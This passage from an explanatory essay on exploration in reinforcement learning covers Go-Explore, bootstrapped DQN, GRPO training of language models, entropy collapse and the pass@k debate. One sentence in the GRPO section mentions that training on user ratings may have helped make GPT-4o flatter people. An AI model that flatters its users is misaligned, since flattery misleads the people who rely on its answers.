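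A second problem is derailment, in which the agent knows the way back to a promising state but random actions throw it off course. If 5% of its actions are random and the route takes 100 steps, it completes the route without a random action only 0.6% of the time, and more randomness lowers that figure further.

Their method, Go-Explore, separates returning from exploring:

1. Choose a state from an archive of states the agent has already reached.
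2. Return to it without any exploration, for example by restoring a saved game.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new states to the archive, along with the route to each, and repeat.

In the 20-step task, always returning to the furthest saved state would take two tries per step on average, or about 40 in total. *Go-Explore* (2019), the original paper on the method, compares this to lighting a house room by room. The method shrinks each image and treats images that then look alike as one state. It finds nothing new if it groups too many images together, while grouping too few makes the archive of saved states unmanageable.

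The saved routes are fixed lists of actions, which fail if the game responds slightly differently. Go-Explore therefore uses them as demonstrations to train a policy that can cope with random changes. This policy averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge. When the researchers gave the archive the details that matter (the player's position, room, level and keys), the average rose to 1,731,645. This was above the human record of 1.2 million, and the gain was far larger than any change of bonus had produced.

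Go-Explore also worked on a task in which a simulated robot arm earned a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a count bonus found none either, although it had the same state descriptions and 50 times as much training as Go-Explore's exploration phase. Training on the successful routes that Go-Explore found produced a policy that succeeded in 99% of trials.

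These results rely on a simulator that can restore a saved state, which a physical robot can't do. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that learns a policy for returning to earlier states, so the simulator doesn't have to restore them.

Language models can also write simulators. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a model use recorded play to write a program that imitates Montezuma's Revenge. The program predicted the result of the chosen action correctly 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for an earlier method. But errors still build up quickly in a long plan. If they were independent, five predictions in a row would all be right less than 3% of the time.

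In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) asked a coding agent running GPT-5.4 to write programs that play Atari games directly. The agent's programs got the maximum score on Breakout, where rewards are frequent, but only 400 points in one run of Montezuma's Revenge, where the program followed an almost fixed route of 86 longer moves. Weng suggests that such programs need long-term memory and a way to return to earlier points in the search, which are the two main features of Go-Explore. Weng had not tested the stronger models that have since come out.

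### Following one guess for a whole episode

Thompson sampling draws a new guess for each visitor, which works because the headline shown to one visitor doesn't affect the next visitor's choice. In a long task, a new guess at one step can undo the progress made at earlier steps. If an agent facing 20 untried steps drew new values at every step, it might favour the right action only half the time, and would then need about a million episodes to reach the reward.

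Bootstrapped DQN makes the agent keep the same guess for a whole episode. DQN is a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The bootstrapped version trains several such estimates on different random samples of the agent's experience and picks one to follow at the start of each episode. If that estimate puts a high value on the far end of the task, Q-learning passes the value back to the earlier steps, so the agent can take all 20 right actions in one episode.

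*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) tested this on chains of N states. It gives 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes as a conservative minimum for methods that explore without looking several steps ahead, which is over a million for a chain of 31 states. Bootstrapped DQN was the only method tested that coped well as the chains got longer, and even a version of it that switched estimates at every step did not.

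Chains can be easier than they look if the right action is the same in every state. A network that learns to prefer that action in one state tends to prefer it everywhere, and *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) found that even epsilon-greedy could solve the task in this case. Chains in which the right action varies are a better test of exploration.

The estimates also have to differ for places the agent hasn't reached. If the agent has never received a reward, training can push all the estimates towards zero. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) prevents this by giving each estimate its own fixed random function, like those in DEVOTE. On chains where the right action varied, several bootstrapped methods beat epsilon-greedy, but only the one with these functions could solve large problems.

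### Ignoring the reward

Novelty search drops the reward. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of policies and makes modified copies of the ones it selects. Novelty search selects the policies whose behaviour differs most from what earlier policies have done, rather than those that come closest to the goal, as the usual version does.

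For the coffee robot, the relevant behaviour could be where it stops. Stopping at the wall would count as novel only for the first few policies. A policy that reached the door would then score well even though it stopped further from the machine, and its modified copies could explore the next room. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search significantly outperformed search guided by the objective at navigating mazes and making a two-legged robot walk.

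This is good evidence that an objective can hinder a search, but both tasks had a fairly small range of relevant behaviour. In a maze, a policy that keeps stopping in new places will eventually reach the exit, but a robot in a large city could visit new places for years without finding the right coffee machine. Novelty search also needs someone to choose which differences count as new, much as Go-Explore needs a rule for grouping states.

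### Does the agent learn from what it finds?

Better exploration doesn't help if the agent finds a good sequence of actions but can't learn to repeat it. *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) measures this by comparing an agent's average score with the average of its best 5% of episodes. The best episodes typically scored two to three times as much. On Montezuma's Revenge, DQN averaged close to zero even though it regularly produced much better episodes.

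Adding RND raised the scores of the best episodes more than the average score, so the gap between them widened. Larger networks also widened it. Berseth concludes that learning from experience is often a bigger problem than exploration, and that better exploration methods may look ineffective because the agent fails to learn from what they find.

Part of the gap could be luck. An agent that scores 100 in a random 5% of episodes and zero in the rest averages 5, while its best 5% average 100, even if no policy could do better. So Berseth also tested games with no randomness, where repeating the same actions always gives the same score, and still found large gaps. But DQN's random actions caused some of these gaps. When Berseth turned off the random actions in a simplified version of Breakout, the score came close to that of the best episodes, because the agent had already learned most of what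 it needed.

The measure also can't detect rewards that the agent never found. PPO found no reward on the robot-arm task, so its average and its best 5% were both zero, and so was the gap. A large gap suggests working on how the agent learns or how many random actions it takes. A small gap with a low score suggests working on exploration, but more random actions may not help. In *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), the researchers suspected that their agent explored too little, so they tried making 20% to 50% of its actions random. The agent still did badly, and they changed the rewards.

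*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) reports that modern systems with neural networks still rely on rules of thumb for exploration. For physical systems such as robots, nobody yet has a general method that guarantees stability, safety and efficient learning at the same time.

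## Do language models explore enough, in training and when they choose?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its policy gives a probability to every possible next token. Each token is an action, so solving a maths problem takes a long series of actions with a reward only at the end. A new game-playing agent starts with random actions, but a language model has already learned from a large amount of text and can solve many problems some of the time. Reinforcement learning then has to work with the attempts the model already produces.

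Much of this training uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or code that has to pass tests. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward doesn't depend on user ratings, which may have helped to make GPT-4o flatter people. GRPO, one of the most widely used methods, compares attempts in groups:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the program scores each one.
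2. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Many versions also divide this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
3. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

If the model gets two of eight attempts right, the average reward is 0.25. Before any division, each right attempt then has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards from that group don't change the model.

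With groups of eight, a problem that the model solves half the time almost always gives a mixed group. If the model solves it 10% of the time, 57% of groups are mixed. That share falls to 8% when the model solves it 1% of the time, and to less than 1% when it solves it 0.1% of the time. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems just beyond a model's ability therefore contribute least to its training.

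### The key and the hammer

It is hard to tell how strong a real language model's habits are, so *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle world in which the strength of habits can be set. In one puzzle, a player finds a locked chest with a key and a hammer beside it. Normally, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. But in 5% of cases the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure looks the same, so the player can't tell from one failed try with the key whether the lock has changed.

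The probability that the lock has changed, π, rises from 5% to 21% after the key fails once, and to 57% after it fails twice. If the player has one try left, the key works with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π. The hammer is more likely to work once π is above 44%, so the player should switch after two failures.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games. The scripted player in these games switched to the hammer with exactly the probability that the lock had changed, and the models learned to do the same. Reinforcement learning then made them more decisive:

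| Failures of the key | Probability that the lock has changed | Model chooses the hammer, before | Model chooses the hammer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |

This training moved the models towards the better choice in both directions, rather than just strengthening the habit of using the key, which earns most of the rewards. It closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the starting models and the best possible policy.

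These models already tried the hammer at the right moments. The researchers next made early switching rarer in the 9 million games. When the games included the hammer in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 training runs with small groups learned to switch. When they included it in at most 1 of 232, none of 90 runs did. Training made the problem worse by cutting the small probability that the models gave to the hammer by a quarter to a half. As with any policy gradient method, a rare action seldom got credit, and here the models kept earning rewards by using the key.

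The world had nine such rules, each with its own obstacle and tools. In 138 of 210 runs at various levels of rarity, the model didn't learn to switch tools for any of the rules. It learned to switch for all nine in 53 runs, and for some but not all in only 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching to that tool rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general skill of trying the other tool after the usual one fails.

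### Counting the groups that can teach something

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict which runs would succeed before training began. They calculated the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches to the hammer and wins:

expected successful groups = Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ]

Here N is the number of attempts in a group, and qᵢ is the starting model's chance of switching and winning in one attempt at problem i. The sum covers every group in the run. A run had about a one in ten chance of learning to switch with 10 expected successful groups, an even chance with about 35, and about a nine in ten chance with 80.

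This count explains why larger groups did worse with the same number of attempts. A run of 102,400 attempts can be split into 25,600 groups of four or 400 groups of 256. The lock has changed in about 20 of the 400 problems given to the large groups, so at most about 20 of those groups can contain a win with the hammer. Only 1 of 10 runs with groups of 256 learned to switch, compared with 9 of 10 with groups of four. When the researchers went through the same 400 problems eight times, all 10 runs learned to switch.

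A larger budget also helped with the switch that none of the 90 runs had learned. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned it at the 1-in-232 level, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. For a switch ten times rarer, the count implies that half of the runs would succeed with about 40 times the original budget.

Restarting didn't help. With the whole budget in one long run, 9 of 10 starting models learned to switch. When the researchers split the same budget into eight short runs from the same starting point, only 3 of 10 learned to switch in any run. Each restart went back to the same model and lost any progress from the previous run, whereas the restarts in Amazon's layout search began from new random layouts.

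The researchers also changed the training recipe in twelve ways and repeated the main tests, for a total of 910 runs. The number of successful groups always predicted the results better than the number of attempts or problems, but some recipes needed two or three times as many groups. The figure of 35 therefore applies only to this world and this recipe. The largest model had 85 million parameters and the whole language had 108 tokens, so there is no reason to expect the same number for a commercial model. More generally, a failed run may only mean that the budget was too small.

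### Entropy collapse

Even a model that starts out trying many approaches can stop doing so during training. Researchers track this with policy entropy, which for a single choice of token is

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each possible token. If the model gives two tokens a 50% chance each, H is 0.69. If it gives one of them 99%, H is 0.06. Training logs usually report the average over all the tokens that the model writes.

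Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models from four families. Entropy fell almost at once and kept falling towards zero. After a twelfth of the training, it had lost 73% of its starting value, and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in test performance. A simple formula fitted the results:

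R = −a·exp(H) + b

R is the test score, and a and b are constants that the researchers fit to each case. When entropy reaches zero, R is b − a, and under this formula the model can't improve further. If entropy starts at 0.5 and falls by 73%, to 0.135, the model has made (e^0.5 − e^0.135)/(e^0.5 − 1), or 78%, of its possible gain, which is close to what Cui and colleagues measured. On this view, a model improves by losing entropy, and it loses most of it very early.

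Entropy falls because training mostly reinforces what the model already tends to do. If a token with a 90% probability appears in a successful attempt, raising its probability narrows the policy. Raising the probability of a successful token from 5% would broaden it, but the model rarely writes that token. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, added up both kinds of change in a 7-billion-parameter model. The narrowing changes far outweighed the broadening ones during the first 50 steps, when entropy dropped sharply from about 0.25.

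### Is low entropy the problem?

The formula describes ordinary training runs, in which entropy falls while scores rise, but it doesn't show that the fall causes the rise. A model can improve without losing much entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) added a bonus for entropy whenever it dropped below its starting level. Entropy then stayed near that level, and the model's accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, kept rising and passed that of a model trained without the bonus.

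Jin and colleagues also measured how closely entropy and performance moved together across their trained models, on a scale from −1 to 1. For average accuracy on five maths tests, the correlations were between −0.15 and 0.42. On a coding test the correlation was −0.89, meaning that models with lower entropy tended to do better, while on an instruction-following test it was 0.63. These results all come from one starting model, but they show that entropy alone is a poor guide to performance.

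Lowering entropy for its own sake doesn't work for long either. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for being confident, without checking their answers. Scores generally rose for about 20 training steps and then fell, in some cases below where they started.

Entropy also doesn't distinguish variety among correct methods from variety that includes wrong ones. Suppose a model has two correct ways to solve a problem, each with a 25% probability, and eight wrong ones with 6.25% each. If each way counts as a single choice, the model's entropy is 2.08. Training could leave the two correct ways at 50% each, or one correct way and one wrong way at 50% each. Entropy falls to 0.69 in both cases, but the first model is always right and keeps both correct methods, while the second is right half the time and has lost one of them.

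Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separated these cases in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using six training methods. On the same questions, the models were more uncertain in failed attempts than in successful ones, so a good part of the entropy was in the failures. But training also reduced the variety of correct strategies in every model for which they could report it, to between 84% and 99.9% of the original level.

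The method that drove entropy closest to zero raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a standard maths test from 36% to 71%. But the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 94.8% to 89.6%. Yu and colleagues ran each method only once per model size, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

### Does training only sharpen what a model can already do?

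This drop in problems solved over many attempts is the centre of a longer dispute. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models, meaning the same models before reinforcement learning. They used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. An invented test with two problems shows how the ranking can reverse:

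| | Problem A, each attempt | Problem B, each attempt | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in maths, coding and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

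A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer, so the researchers read the working behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On one set of school maths problems, the base model had solved 25 questions that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had valid reasoning. The coding results were similar, and guessing is very unlikely to produce code that passes every test.

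Someone who wants a correct answer on the first try is still better off with the trained model. A high pass@128 is useful mainly when something can pick out a correct attempt, such as a set of tests for a program. It also matters for further training, because a model can't learn from correct answers it no longer produces.

Later work has repeated this result and partly explained it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems the base model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, so training seldom reinforces the right approach. Training on other problems changes the same network and can make the model lose the rare solution.

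Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined 29 school maths problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts. This is weak evidence about hard problems, because the base model's average success rate on these problems was already 23.5% per attempt. In another model, much of the early gain came from putting answers into a format the grading program could read.

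### Evidence that training can add more

Du and colleagues also continued training for 2,000 steps after the gains seemed to have stopped. Accuracy, ignoring formatting errors, rose from 30% to 41%, so longer training improved the reasoning. Du's and Cai's teams both cite *ProRL* (Liu and others, 2025), which reported that prolonged training can expand the range of problems a model solves. This fits the puzzle world, where learning a switch that had looked impossible took four to eight times the budget.

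Cai and colleagues tried to make the uninformative problems useful. Their curriculum has three steps, which they repeat three times:

1. Let the model make 256 attempts at each training problem, and sort the problems by how many attempts it needs.
2. Pick 20 problems near the edge of its ability, half of which it solved only after many attempts and half of which it never solved. Train it on solutions to these from a teacher model.
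3. Run ordinary group-based training on a range of problems that is hard for the model but still gives enough mixed groups.

Across five models, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model's failures separately, the base models failed to solve 538 test problems in 256 attempts each. The curriculum models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

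This is good evidence that a model's range can grow, but the method also used the teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning, so we can't attribute the growth to reinforcement learning alone.

The average for ordinary training also combines very different results. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, ordinary training lowered pass@256 from 53% to 37% for a Llama model and raised it from 23% to 37% for Qwen3-8B. Some of Qwen3-8B's rise may come from better formatting or shorter answers. Before training, it got only 20% of single attempts right on a standard maths test, while a closely related base model scored 76% on the same test in another study.

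In that other study, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues asked which decisions make a trained model better. They ran a base model and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems and compared the two models' most likely tokens at each step. If the tokens matched, they sampled the next token from the base model's distribution as usual. If not, they used the trained model's token.

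The two models disagreed on only about 4% of tokens, but borrowing those tokens gave most of the benefit:

| Method | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, using its own most likely token wherever the two disagree, after the same opening | 14.7% |
| Base model with the trained model's tokens at those places | 18.4% |
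| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model always opened with "Alright", and that word alone recovered about a third of its advantage. It also often wrote "Wait", as people do when they stop to check something. But forcing the base model to write "Wait" by a fixed rule cut its score to 4.5%, so the benefit depends on writing it in the right places.

The researchers also tried sharpening in the strict sense, by favouring whole answers that were already likely under the base model. On the AIME problems, this did no better than always taking the most likely token. So the trained model had learned to make some choices that the base model would usually not make, even when its most likely answers were favoured.

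With 256 attempts per problem, the base and trained models each solved about 61% to 62% of the problems, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The combination solved 67.5%. Its lead was statistically significant over the trained model but fell just short of significance over the base model. A system can therefore keep the trained model's useful choices without its loss of variety, though the combination has to run both models for every token. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown that training creates reasoning the base model could never produce.

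The dispute may be impossible to settle in those terms, because a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability. In the 20-step task, an agent choosing at random already succeeds once in a million episodes. If training raises its chance of the right action from 50% to 99% at each step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Even if this counts as sharpening, it turns a useless agent into a reliable one. It is more useful to compare how many attempts a success takes before and after training.

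These experiments used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and usually short training, so they can't establish a limit for the most advanced systems, which in 2026 solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

### Keeping rare approaches alive

The simplest remedy changes a limit on how far GRPO can raise a token's probability. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of attempts. To keep them from going too far, it stops raising the probability of a token from a successful attempt once it reaches 1.2 times its value when the model wrote the attempt. This limit holds back rare tokens but not common ones. A token that started at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, while one that started at 90% never reaches it because its probability can't exceed 100%.

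Raising the limit to 1.28 lets the probability of rare successful tokens increase more with each batch. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, this small change prevented entropy collapse and even increased entropy.

The limit has no effect when a method makes only one update per batch. For that case, Xu and colleagues reweight the updates directly. Suppose the narrowing updates in one batch would lower entropy by 3 units and the broadening ones would raise it by 1. Their method multiplies the narrowing updates by 0.5 and the broadening ones by 1.5, so each group changes entropy by 1.5 units in opposite directions and entropy stays roughly level. They report better final results than the methods they compared it with, on six maths tests and two models. But the method treats all entropy alike, so it may preserve variety in errors as well as in correct solutions.

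Cui and colleagues instead restrain the few tokens that reduce entropy most. *Recipe*, their page for the verl training library, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. When Yu and colleagues tried one version, however, their 7-billion-parameter model's score on a maths test fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, so nearly every attempt failed. With almost no mixed groups left, further training couldn't fix the problem.

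Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, reward variety among strategies, which comes closer to what matters. They score sets of attempts by

average reward × diversity

where another language model judges which attempts use the same strategy. Suppose a model makes four attempts. Three succeed with the same method, and the fourth fails with a new one. Take every possible set of three, and let diversity be the number of different strategies divided by three. The set of three successes scores 1 × 1/3 = 0.33. Each set that includes the failure scores 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44.

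An attempt's advantage is then the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average over all sets. The failed attempt gets about +0.03, instead of the −0.75 it would get under ordinary group scoring, and each success gets about −0.01 instead of +0.25. The model therefore keeps trying the new method even though it hasn't worked yet, much as a confidence bound keeps a headline in use after a bad start.

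If all four attempts fail, every set scores zero, however varied the attempts are. Rewarding sets can therefore preserve alternatives only on problems the model sometimes solves. Problems it never solves require more attempts, easier problems that build up to them, or solutions from another source. Orney and colleagues report gains of up to 20% in pass@k on maths tests.

### Choosing among options in a conversation

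A language model may also have to explore while someone is using it, for example when an agent picks the next A/B test for a shop. Its weights stay fixed during the conversation, so the only record of what it has tried is the text in its context window.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, described simple bandit problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and asked them to choose between the options. The researchers tried many prompts, but only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when the prompt asked it to reason step by step and gave it a summary of past results prepared outside the model. They concluded that harder problems might require special training.

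All three models are now old, so their results are mostly of historical interest. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested exploration and exploitation separately. Models that reason at length before answering were the most promising at exploitation, which means picking the best option from the data they had, but at the time they were too slow or expensive for many uses.

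Training can change how a model explores when it is later used. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Schmied and others in which reinforcement learning made language-model agents less greedy in bandit tasks. The small models that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained learned to stop using a failing tool at about the right time, provided that they had sometimes done so during training and succeeded.

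They also gave individual decisions from their puzzles to OLMo-3-7B, an open model from late 2025, and told it that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time. After a single failure, the finished model preferred the other tool 95% of the time when its expectations about the usual tool were weak, and 74% when they were strong. With one try left, switching that soon is right only if rules change more than about 14% of the time. In a world like the first puzzle, where 5% of locks have changed, the model would be giving up on the key too early, which is another case of the hot stove effect.
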